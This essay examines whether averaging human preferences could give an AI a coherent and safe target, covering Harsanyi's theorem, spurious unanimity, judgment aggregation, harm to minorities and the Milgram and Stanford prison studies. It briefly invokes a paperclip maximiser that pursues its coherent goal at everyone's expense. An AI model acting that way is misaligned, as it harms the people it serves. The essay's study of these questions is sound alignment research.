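They give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each scores winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. A group that respected unanimity would have to prefer the duel too. But the average of their values is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so the duel is worse than calling it off, however likely either man is to win.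 The averaged preferences are coherent, but they go against a choice that both men made. Unequal weights could change this only if one man had more than five-sixths of the total.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that this problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser studied rules that combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one utility function. Mongin studied groups that must choose as a single rational person would, using one set of probabilities and one utility function. In both cases, when people's beliefs and values can differ freely, only a dictatorship can guarantee that the group respects every unanimous preference.

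Mongin (2017) called agreement like that of the duellists "spurious unanimity". The men agree to do something terrible only because their disagreements about values and facts cancel out.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a group can disregard such agreement. They require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that a group meets this requirement exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) defends a related restriction on the grounds that tastes can't be wrong, while incompatible beliefs suggest that someone is mistaken. It counts unanimity only if some belief that everyone could share would justify everyone's choice. No shared belief could justify the duel for both men, because they can't both have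 a better than five-in-six chance of winning.

These repairs seem reasonable, but they make the group coherent by allowing it to overrule its members. Idealisation can remove the need to overrule them. If both gentlemen learn that they are evenly matched, each expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2 and neither wants to fight. If they learn that one of them would win nine times out of ten, he expects 0.4 and the other expects −4.4. They then disagree about whether to fight, so there is no unanimous preference to overrule. Once everyone has the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. Correcting people's knowledge therefore helps make the average coherent as well as better informed, provided the builders do it before averaging.

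Giving people the same evidence may not make them agree. Ana and Ben still disagreed about the bridge after both learned of the crack, because they started from different opinions. To make them agree fully, the AI might have to replace their probabilities with its own. The average would then be coherent, but only as reliable as the AI's judgement of the facts.

Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes cases in which people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose a machine is safe if two switches are in the same position and unsafe otherwise. Ana has seen one switch and Ben has seen the other, so both put the chance of safety at 50%, though between them they know the answer. A rule that relies on shared beliefs would accept the 50%. If the builders first pooled what people know, Ana and Ben would both know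 whether the machine is safe.

### Voting on goals and beliefs together

The builders might instead let people vote on goals and beliefs one at a time. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI should destroy a plant if and only if both the plant is poisonous and poisonous plants ought to be destroyed.

| | The plant is poisonous | Poisonous plants ought to be destroyed | Destroy this plant |
|---|---|---|---|
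| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana, Ben and Cem are each consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for destroying the plant and a majority refuses to destroy it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that for claims connected in this way, no rule, majority voting included, can work for every combination of consistent individual views, count all people equally, treat all claims alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views.

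The builders could avoid the contradiction by letting people vote only on the reasons and deducing the policy from them, in which case the AI would destroy the plant, or by letting people vote only on the policy, in which case it would leave the plant alone. The outcome therefore depends on which procedure they choose. Goertzel's search for a consistent view close to everyone's would not settle the matter by similarity alone, because Ana's, Ben's and Cem's views tie for closest to the population if distance is the number of answers that differ. Evidence or compactness would have to break the tie.

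Averaging degrees of confidence avoids the contradiction. Confidences of two-thirds in each reason and one-third in both together are consistent. An AI can combine these numbers with utilities to decide what to do, without converting them into a yes or no on each claim.

### An average mind

Another problem with a constructed average human is that averaging the traits of many people may produce a combination that none of them has. In the best-known illustration, *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) took ten measurements useful for designing clothes from 4,063 US Air Force flyers and looked for a man who was roughly average in all ten. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, which usually included 25% to 30% of the men.

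Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Adding sleeve length left 143, and the next two measurements left 73 and then 28. Nobody was average in all ten measurements. Based on the numbers Daniels gives for each measurement, only about six men would have remained after the first five if the measurements had been unrelated, rather than 28. People's measurements are therefore related, but not closely enough to produce an average man. Daniels also checked 100 other measurements of one of the two men who were average in the first nine, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

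The study shows that an all-round average body is very rare, but it doesn't show that such a body wouldn't work. A man with ten average measurements would presumably be healthy. The problem for the builders is that some traits have to fit together, and their averages may not. In the 19th century, the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected to the idea of an average man because the average of several right-angled triangles is generally not right-angled. For example, triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and of 5, 12 and 13 average to one with sides of 4, 8 and 9, which is not right-angled because 4² + 8² is 80, while 9² is 81.

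Something similar could happen with minds. Suppose a person's risk of hurting someone is their anger multiplied by their lack of self-control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana scores 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for lack of self-control, and Ben scores 0.1 and 0.9. Each has a risk of 0.09. Their average scores 0.5 on both traits and has a risk of 0.25, nearly three times as high. Yudkowsky's plan to set admired abilities near the top of the human range would help if the builders recognised self-control as one of them. They would also need to know which other traits interact in this way.

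### Whether averaging adds conflict

Phil Goetz (2010), in *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, argued that averages generally have this kind of problem. He was responding to suggestions that builders could implement CEV by averaging people's value systems. In his model, each value i has a strength vᵢ between 0 and 1. Each pair of values has a connection cᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, which measures how far they recommend the same behaviour. A person's internal conflict is

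−Σ cᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

summed over all pairs of values, so it is low when strongly held values support one another.

Goetz compares the average with a patchwork person, built by taking each value from a randomly selected member of the population. He proves that the average has as much internal conflict as these patchwork people have on average. He thinks real people's values fit together better than a patchwork's, because evolution and reflection reduce conflicts. He points out that political values come in clusters, and that he seldom meets vegetarians who oppose welfare or loggers who campaign for animal rights. If he is right, the average must have more internal conflict than real people typically do.

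The algebra is sound. The extra conflict equals Σ cᵢⱼ × cov(vᵢ, vⱼ), where the covariance is positive if people who hold one value strongly tend to hold the other strongly too. Averaging therefore adds conflict only if compatible values tend to occur in the same people, or conflicting values in different people. If people's values were statistically independent, averaging would add none. Goetz admits that the clusters might be products of party politics, which would make them weaker evidence that the values belong together.

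Goetz's example has three values, A, B and C. A and B support each other, B and C support each other, and A and C conflict, with connections of 1, 1 and −1. One person holds the values at strengths of 0, 1 and 1, and another at 1, 1 and 0. Each has a conflict of −1. Their average, with strengths of ½, 1 and ½, has a higher conflict of −0.75, and raising A to 1 brings it back to −1. Goetz concludes that an average is unstable, because a mind that wanted to reduce its conflicts would move away from it. But the original value systems are not very stable either. The first person could raise A from 0 to 1 and then lower C from 1 to 0 without any change in conflict, ending with the second person's values.

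Readers of the post objected that values can conflict without contradicting each other. Someone who wants a large loaf and a cheap loaf has conflicting values by Goetz's measure, because large loaves usually cost more, but this shopper can weigh size against price. Another reader argued that averaging people who see abortion mainly as harm to the foetus with people who see mainly the hardship to women produces a mind that takes both seriously. Such a mind has more internal conflict, but it may also have fewer of the biases that sort people into neat camps. Goetz conceded in the discussion that he needed to better justify his claim that more conflict is worse.

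So Goetz has not shown that averaged preferences are incoherent. A weighted sum can contain any number of trade-offs and still meet all four conditions for consistent choice. His point about stability is more relevant to a constructed average human, which may try to settle its conflicts when it reflects on its own character during idealisation. An AI that already has a fixed utility function has no similar reason to change it.

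### What a demonstration would require

Builders could easily show that their AI's final target is coherent, since even averaging random numbers gives a ranking without contradictions. It would be much harder to show that the target represents preferences people have, or would have after idealisation. Yudkowsky's measures of muddle and spread suggest what to check, although he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

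To detect muddle, the builders would have to check each person's idealised preferences for contradictions before averaging them. The simplest circular preferences involve three options, and a list of 1,000 outcomes contains about 166 million sets of three. Some muddled preferences aren't circular. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. The builders could assign a utility to giving Fred box B, but they would be partly inventing the number.

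Running the extrapolation many times with small variations could reveal spread in the results. Suppose Fred scores a policy at 0 in half of the runs and at 1 in the other half. His average is 0.5, the same as if every run had ended at 0.5, but no future Fred holds that view. Idealising his character could increase the spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become could affect a huge number of later decisions. It could also reduce the spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

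Averaging hides both problems because it produces a number however muddled or unpredictable the people are. Yudkowsky's rule for CEV was that a young AI facing too much spread and muddle should leave the problem open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. An averaged target would need a similar rule, and the builders would have to decide how much spread and muddle to tolerate.

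Even if the average were shown to be coherent, it might not be a good target. The four conditions only require preferences to fit together, so a coherent agent can be cruel. A coherent sum also may not measure how well people's lives are going. According to Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add up numbers derived from choices between gambles, but not that those numbers measure well-being. Greaves replies that well-being may have had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one. That would answer their objection, but people can still want things that are bad for others.

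Coherence of this kind also leaves no room for absolute rights. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals have against collectives and that resist aggregation. Someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of torturing an innocent person, whatever the benefit to others, violates continuity. In a weighted sum, enough small benefits to other people outweigh any finite harm to one person. Utilitarians may accept this, but anyone who believes in absolute rights would think the AI had become coherent by giving up something important.

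A paperclip maximiser meets all four conditions if it ranks gambles by the expected number of paperclips. Because its preferences are coherent, it would make as many paperclips as it could, whereas with circular preferences it might waste time making paperclips and melting them down again.

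## Which harmful preferences averaging removes

A preference is harmful here if acting on it would badly hurt someone, by the victim's own standards. Averaging weakens a harmful preference if different people's versions of it favour different outcomes, or if enough other people want the opposite. It does not change any preference that everyone shares.

### How far quirks cancel

In the cancellation model, each person's preferences combine a shared part with a personal deviation of typical size σ. If the deviations are independent, their average over n people has a typical size of about σ/√n, or about σ/89,000 for eight billion people. But people get their opinions from parents, neighbours, preachers and newspapers, so their deviations are unlikely to be independent.

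Suppose any two people's deviations have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average, which is the square of its typical deviation, is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term comes from individuals and shrinks as the population grows. The second comes from pairs of people who lean the same way, and it approaches ρσ². The average's typical deviation therefore never falls below σ√ρ, however many people the builders include.

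| Correlation between people | Share of σ left after averaging eight billion people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/89,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1/1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1/100 |
| 0.01 | 1/10 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 |

If the correlation between people's quirks is only 0.01, averaging eight billion people cancels those quirks no better than averaging 100 independent people would. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares.

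One contributor to an AI forum argues that cultural influences largely average out over humanity, because people grow up with so many different religions, customs and surroundings. The model supports this up to a point. If there are 100 equally large, independent cultures, and the correlation between two members of the same culture is 0.25, averaging reduces a typical deviation to a twentieth of its size. If the cultures merged into one, averaging would only halve it. The same contributor expects globalisation to keep making cultures more alike, especially if AIs start to influence what people value, so averaging may work less well in future. Cultures can also share a fault without copying it from each other. For example, many past societies accepted slavery, and averaging across them would not have cancelled that.

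Another forum writer applies the idea to history. People with unusual preferences gain power and pull humanity off course, but others with different preferences replace them, so their effects may cancel out. If pizza lovers rule for a century and seafood lovers rule for the next, their particular tastes cancel out, while both promote tasty food. The writer doesn't hold this view strongly and admits there may be too much noise for it to be useful. The argument also assumes that rulers' quirks are independent. If people who seek power tend to be more ruthless than the rest, the effects of their ruthlessness add up over the centuries. An AI built from the preferences of people alive at one moment would also reflect the latest rulers' influence on those preferences.

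### Grudges, hatred, indifference and cruelty

Private grudges are the easiest harmful preferences for averaging to remove. Fred wants Steve dead, but Steve wants to live, probably more strongly, and his family and friends want him to live too. Hardly anyone else has an opinion. As long as people's grudges have different targets, the preferences in favour of almost every target outweigh those against them. This changes when many people have a grudge against the same person. If ten million people would each gain a thousandth of a unit from seeing a disgraced politician suffer, their gains add up to 10,000 units, while the politician might lose 50.

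Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* proposes combining people's goals and beliefs without extrapolating them. A forum commenter objected that this would keep people's wishes to kill outsiders and so destroy the world. Whether the objection holds depends partly on whether those wishes have scattered or shared targets. Goertzel counts Fred's wish to kill Steve as part of Fred's volition, but his method looks for a set of goals that resembles everyone's on average, and including that wish would make the set less like almost everybody else's. The objection is stronger for a widely hated group, because a wish to harm its members could make the set more typical. When another commenter asked how anyone knew that CEV would do better, the first conceded that Yudkowsky had never specified the extrapolation procedure and that some versions of it would fail too.

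Hatred of a minority can be worked out exactly. Suppose the minority is a share m of the population, each member loses L if the AI expels them, and everybody else gains h. Expulsion raises the average when

(1 − m)h > mL

If the whole majority hates a minority that makes up 10% of the population, averaging prevents the minority's expulsion only if each member's loss is at least nine times each hater's gain. For a minority of 1%, the loss must be at least 99 times the gain, so smaller minorities get less protection. If only a fifth of the majority hates that 1% and the rest don't care, a loss about 20 times the gain is enough. If the other four-fifths would each be as upset by the expulsion as each hater would be pleased, the minority is safe whatever its own loss.

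If two equally large groups hate each other, their hatreds cancel on the question of which group should suffer, but not on whether both should. Suppose each person's score falls by s if their own group suffers and rises by h if the other group does. Ruining both groups then changes everyone's score by h − s, so the average favours peace if people care about their own group more than they hate the other, and ruining both groups if they hate more than they care.

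A minority can also win a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident, and other researchers proposed turning each person's answers into a list of weights and averaging the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for two groups, each with uniform preferences. In their model, a minority of 20% wins a smaller share of disputes the more the groups disagree. It wins about 18% if they disagree on a third of all choices, 16% if they disagree on half, and only 6% if they disagree on five-sixths.

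Those figures assume that both groups report their preferences honestly. If they can misreport them, the majority can exaggerate to offset whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the reports settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. An AI that could read people's preferences directly would avoid this second problem, but not the first.

Indifference, unlike hatred, adds nothing to either side when people's preferences are summed. *The case against the case against AI alignment*, a forum post, accepts another writer's claim that the vast majority of people have somebody whose suffering they want, excuse or don't care about. It replies that a hateful person who looked inward would probably find that the hatred came from a groundless fear. Even if that is right about hatred, it doesn't explain all indifference, because a person can ignore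 distant strangers without fearing them.

Yudkowsky worried about a case in which only 20% of humanity cares about being nice, or would come to care. The other 80% might support a rule that people may do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. They would lose nothing by it, so the rule would win a vote. Averaging gives the 20% a better chance, because the strength of their objection affects the result. If each of the 80% gains g from the extra freedom and each of the 20% loses k, the rule fails when k is more than four times g. Neither voting nor averaging includes the preferences of the tortured beings.

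The same applies to animals. One forum writer claims that most people accept any harm that doesn't affect them, their family or their friends, as long as their community doesn't condemn it. Asked for evidence, the writer pointed to a documentary about farming, and a critic replied that people's treatment of animals is weak evidence of how they treat other humans. The critic may be right, but if people are kind to one another and indifferent to pigs, averaging their preferences preserves both attitudes. Averaging also dilutes unusual concern for pigs as well as unusual cruelty, because the model treats both as deviations.

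The victim's suffering and other people's disgust usually outweigh a rare but intense wish to be cruel, provided the builders' scaling rule stops a sadist from counting for more than everyone else together. A rare wish may still be satisfied if that takes very little from others. *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a forum discussion of adding up utility functions, gives the example of a slight preference for not wiping out all beetles. The AI keeps a few beetles in a little box and uses almost everything else for some other goal. In the same way, a sadist who wanted to torture newly created beings might be given a small space to do it. Only other people's objections count against this. If eight billion people each objected by a millionth of a unit, the total would be 8,000 units, which might well be enough to prevent it. But they would have to object to cruelty they would never see.

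### Harm that nobody wishes for

Averaging can also seriously harm someone even when nobody has hostile preferences, meaning preferences that other people fare badly. Suppose 100 people live together, and one carries an infection that gives the others a cold every winter. Locking up the carrier for life would benefit each of the other 99 by 1 and harm the carrier by 50. The total is 99 − 50 = 49, so an AI that acted on the averaged preferences would lock up the carrier.

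None of the 99 wants the carrier to suffer. They would be happy with a cure, and an AI that had one would use it, since that would give a higher total. Without a cure, the AI has to weigh many small benefits against one large loss. The larger the population, the smaller each benefit can be and still outweigh the loss. Among eight billion people, each of the others would have to gain only about one 160-millionth of a unit.

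Giving everyone's preferences equal weight doesn't rule out confinement. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who favour aggregating preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi imagines an observer who is equally likely to be anyone. Under confinement, that observer has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50. The expected gain is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so the observer would choose confinement too.

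Ordinary affection helps some people more than others. A carrier without friends would lose their freedom, but if ten of the 99 were the carrier's friends and would each lose 5 instead of gaining 1, the total would be 89 − 50 − 50 = −11, and the carrier would stay free.

Before counting people's preferences, Harsanyi replaced their actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind to choose. He then excluded any true preferences that were clearly antisocial, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help them hurt somebody else out of spite. Harsanyi still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community, but he excluded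 the malicious part of their personality.

Excluding malicious preferences works when malice accounts for enough of the benefit. Suppose 0.6 of each person's gain came from enjoying the carrier's misery and 0.4 from avoiding colds. Without the malicious part, the total is 99 × 0.4 − 50 = −10.4, and the carrier goes free. The original case involves no malice, so the total stays at +49.

Someone also has to decide which preferences are antisocial and should be excluded. A tenant might want to see a crooked landlord ruined out of resentment or out of a sense of justice. Harsanyi acknowledged that moral philosophy still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Yudkowsky similarly noted that building an AI to extrapolate compassion but not hatred requires someone to judge that compassion is good and hatred is bad. He preferred to let that judgement come from people's own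 wish to be better.

Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism gives a better reply. It holds that people should follow whichever general rules would have the best results if everyone knew about them. If people knew that the AI would lock up anyone whose confinement helped enough others, they might all worry about being next. If that worry took half a unit from each of the 99, the total would be 99 × 0.5 − 50 = −0.5. Harsanyi thought such considerations would protect individual rights in nearly all cases. But the protection depends on people being afraid, so the carrier would lose it if the AI could convince them that it would never lock up anybody else.

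The builders could instead forbid the AI to confine anyone for the sake of small benefits to others. But suppose nobody knows yet who the carrier is, and everyone has an equal chance of being it. Confining the carrier then has an expected value of 0.49 units for each person, so they all prefer it, and the ban rules it out. The post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. In this case the loss seems bearable, because each person gives up an expected half a unit and nobody is locked up for life to spare other people colds.

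### Predictability and expected goodness

A defender of averaging might admit all this and still prefer the average to a person picked at random, who could be a sadist. This defence combines two claims, that the average is more predictable than a random person and that we can expect it to be better.

The first claim is probably true, because a random person's deviation is typically about σ, while the average's is close to σ√ρ, which is smaller unless everyone deviates together. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be unable to predict an individual's extrapolated views but still be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal.

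The second claim needs further conditions. Suppose people disagree about a single setting, and the averaged preferences peak at the mean of their favourites. The mean is 3 units away from the least harmful setting, and people's favourites have a standard deviation of 4. If harm equals the square of the distance from the least harmful setting, choosing the mean does 3² = 9 units of harm, while choosing a random person's favourite does 3² + 4² = 25 units on average. The mean does much less harm because squaring makes the harm from extreme favourites very large.

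Now suppose that any setting within 2 units of the best is fine and that anything further away kills everyone. The average is 3 units away, so it is certain to kill everyone. If people's favourite settings follow a bell curve, a person picked at random has about a 30% chance of favouring a safe one. Variation between people helps when their shared bias is fatal, because settings even further from the best do no additional harm.

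The average does better than a random person if most people like some compromise. Suppose 60 people want X and 40 want Y, and each scores their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone scores a third option, Z, at 0.8, the totals are 60 for X, 40 for Y and 80 for Z. Averaging selects Z, while a random person following only their own preferences would never choose it. If Z is harmless to outsiders, averaging is clearly better.

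One forum writer thinks such compromises are common. For example, a pizza lover might be offended that seafood exists, and a seafood lover might feel the same about pizza. Neither can have a perfect world without ruining the other's, but both could be happy enough if they ate what they liked and never saw the other food. More abstractly, both want tasty food, and the writer hopes that many conflicts disappear when preferences are described at this level. A critic replied that nearly everyone also prefers good to bad, but that this doesn't help if they disagree about which situations are good.

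Compromise also depends on people gaining less from each extra unit of resources. *Synthesising divergent preferences* notes that if everyone's utility rises in proportion to resources, or faster, an AI that maximises the sum will devote everything to a single goal. With 60 people on one side and 40 on the other, the 40 get nothing. If utility instead grows with the square root of resources, the larger group gets about 69% and the smaller group 31%. Most ordinary wants, such as food and housing, have diminishing returns of this kind, but a wish to fill the universe with monuments to one's religion might not.

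### Judging the average by its own standard

It is circular to argue that averaging is always better because it selects the outcome with the highest average score. The averaged preferences rank outcomes by that same score, so a random person's choice can't do better on it. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z scores 80, while a random person's choice has an expected score of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. The comparison would favour the average just as much if Z involved torturing somebody outside the population.

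The measure has some independent appeal. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi points out that the average score is also the value of his observer's prospects, so people who want good prospects for themselves have a reason to accept it. But the argument still measures those prospects by the population's own preferences, so it can't show whether those preferences are good. And since nobody imagines being a pig or a newly created mind, their suffering matters only if people happen to care about it.

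Yudkowsky thought that critics of humanity had a circularity problem of their own. If someone says that other people are rotten, he asks, "By comparison to what?" The critic must be imagining something nicer, and that image came from a human mind, where extrapolation could also find it. One reader suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than humanity's, and that most people might adopt it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that CEV was meant to find that out. Another reader wanted some rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky said that the AI would have to learn those rights from somebody, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he expected to get at least three wrong.

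He is right that any standard for criticising the average has to come from someone, but averaging can still override a standard that some people hold. In his example, 20% of humanity objects to torturing created beings, and the other 80% outvote them.

A useful test would need a standard chosen before anyone calculated the average, such as whether the people who fare worst could accept the outcome. Yudkowsky considered a similar check, a "Last Judge", who would be a tolerant and broad-minded person shown the extrapolated outcome and allowed to answer only yes or no. The judge could stop the AI from locking up the carrier, but humanity would then be relying on one person's values to check the average.

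## Evidence that circumstances lead ordinary people to do harm

The case for an average human assumes that ordinary people do harm mainly when their circumstances are bad. Most of the evidence comes from a few famous experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, in which psychologists got ordinary volunteers to hurt strangers or to walk past someone in distress. Researchers have since examined the archives of these experiments and repeated some of them, and their findings do not support all of the original claims.

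### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began recruiting volunteers for what he said was a study of memory at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment, which had 40 male participants aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. Each met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room.

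The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine. Their labels ran from 15 volts ("Slight Shock") to 450 volts, two steps past "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher got a real one of 45 volts beforehand, which made the machine more convincing. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. A teacher who hesitated heard up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he still refused, the session ended.

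Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected about 1% of people to reach 450 volts.

Many of the men found the experience extremely stressful. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. Participants often condemned what they were doing as stupid and senseless, yet most carried on. Milgram thought that their deeply ingrained dispositions not to harm people and to obey legitimate authorities had come into conflict. Only the disposition not to harm people makes the average human look like a good model for an AI.

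Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the original data sheets and combined 21 of the versions, leaving out two in which obedience meant stopping. Across those 21, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to 450 volts, though the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall (1963 version) | 26 of 40 |
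| Learner cries out from the next room (usual baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
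| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The strongest influence was whether the experimenter explicitly told people to raise the voltage. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in an industrial town made no reliable difference. In one of the two versions that Haslam and colleagues left out, all 20 teachers stopped when the experimenter told them to, even though the learner urged them to continue.

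These variations are the best evidence that circumstances lead ordinary people to do harm. When participants could choose the shock level, almost none gave a stranger the maximum, so a wish to hurt people can't explain why most did it under orders. But Milgram's experiments weren't a sample of everyday situations, and *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of how psychologists present human nature, cites historical work suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. The 65% in the first version may therefore be much higher than the rate at which people would obey other harmful orders. Haslam and colleagues also note that the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts.

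### Whether the participants believed in the shocks

A person who thinks the shocks are fake does nothing very wrong by giving them. Milgram said that nearly all his participants were convinced the shocks were real, but his assistant Taketo Murata had compared what participants believed with the level of shock they gave. Gina Perry found this unpublished comparison in the archive. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues reanalysed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019) and found that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts.

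*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the reanalysis used 656 questionnaires. Fifty-six per cent of these participants had refused to continue at some point, and Perry said that believers were two and a half times more likely to refuse. If, for illustration, half of the participants were believers and they refused at 2.5 times the rate of the others, then 80% of the believers would have refused and 20% would have obeyed. An obedience rate of 20% is much less alarming than 65%, though still far above the students' prediction.

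The questionnaires may overstate disbelief, because people filled them in after the experiment, when a man who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say, and perhaps to persuade himself, that he had never believed the shocks were real. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief can't easily explain how participants behaved in Milgram's experiments or the many replications, and that it fits badly with what participants said about the experience. The participants' trembling and nervous laughter support this argument. Disbelief probably inflated Milgram's figures, but it seems unlikely to account for all the obedience.

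### Later replications

For ethical reasons, psychologists can no longer repeat Milgram's whole procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) tested 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests in the version he was copying. In his standard condition, 70% were willing to go past that point, which Andrew Patrick's *Replicating Milgram* describes as statistically indistinguishable from Milgram's result. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, 79% continued to the end. If the same proportion had done so in Burger's standard condition, about 55% would have reached 450 volts. Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse, and they obeyed about as often as the rest. This casts some doubt on how reliably defiant peers reduce obedience, although Burger used one defiant peer and Milgram used two.

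Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment from Poland in 2017. PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reports that 90% of the 80 participants went to the maximum level. This figure isn't directly comparable with Milgram's 65%, because the maximum was the tenth button, equivalent to 150 volts, and all 40 men in Milgram's first version had gone to at least 300 volts. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* also mentions the lower shocks as a possible criticism. The study shows that Polish adults in the 2010s would obey the earlier instructions, but not how many would continue to Milgram's highest level.

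Two more experiments with ten switches found similar rates of obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, half of the 40 participants expected to swap places with the learner afterwards. Eighteen of those 20 pressed every switch, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small, but most participants obeyed even when they had a fairly direct reason to be gentle. In October 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reported that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches when they only tested the learner, compared with 31 of 40 when they had taught the learner first. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it is weak evidence that getting to know someone as a pupil makes people more protective.

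The evidence on conformity is more mixed. In the 1950s Solomon Asch put participants in groups of actors who gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and the participants went along with about a third of the wrong answers. According to Behavioral Scientist, replications in the 1980s found almost no conformity, which may mean Asch measured something peculiar to the 1950s. But Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader again found a rate of about a third in Switzerland in 2023.

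### Two mock prisons

Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment led to a stronger claim, that a role can make people cruel without anyone ordering them to be. In 1971 Zimbardo divided 24 young men at random into guards and prisoners and put them in a mock prison in a university basement. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and some prisoners had broken down. He attributed the guards' behaviour to the situation.

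For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the researchers had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners and had not told them that they were experimental subjects too. The researchers had also collected the data selectively and borrowed much of the design from a prison exercise that Zimbardo's students had run three months earlier. Perry (2025), in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, describes the instructions as coaching in how to dehumanise the prisoners. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* also concludes, from recordings, that merely making people guards had not made them cruel.

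By March 2025, the case against the study was strong enough that Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) discussed retracting it. At most, the experiment shows that some young men will mistreat others when researchers encourage them to. Milgram found something close to this, with much better evidence.

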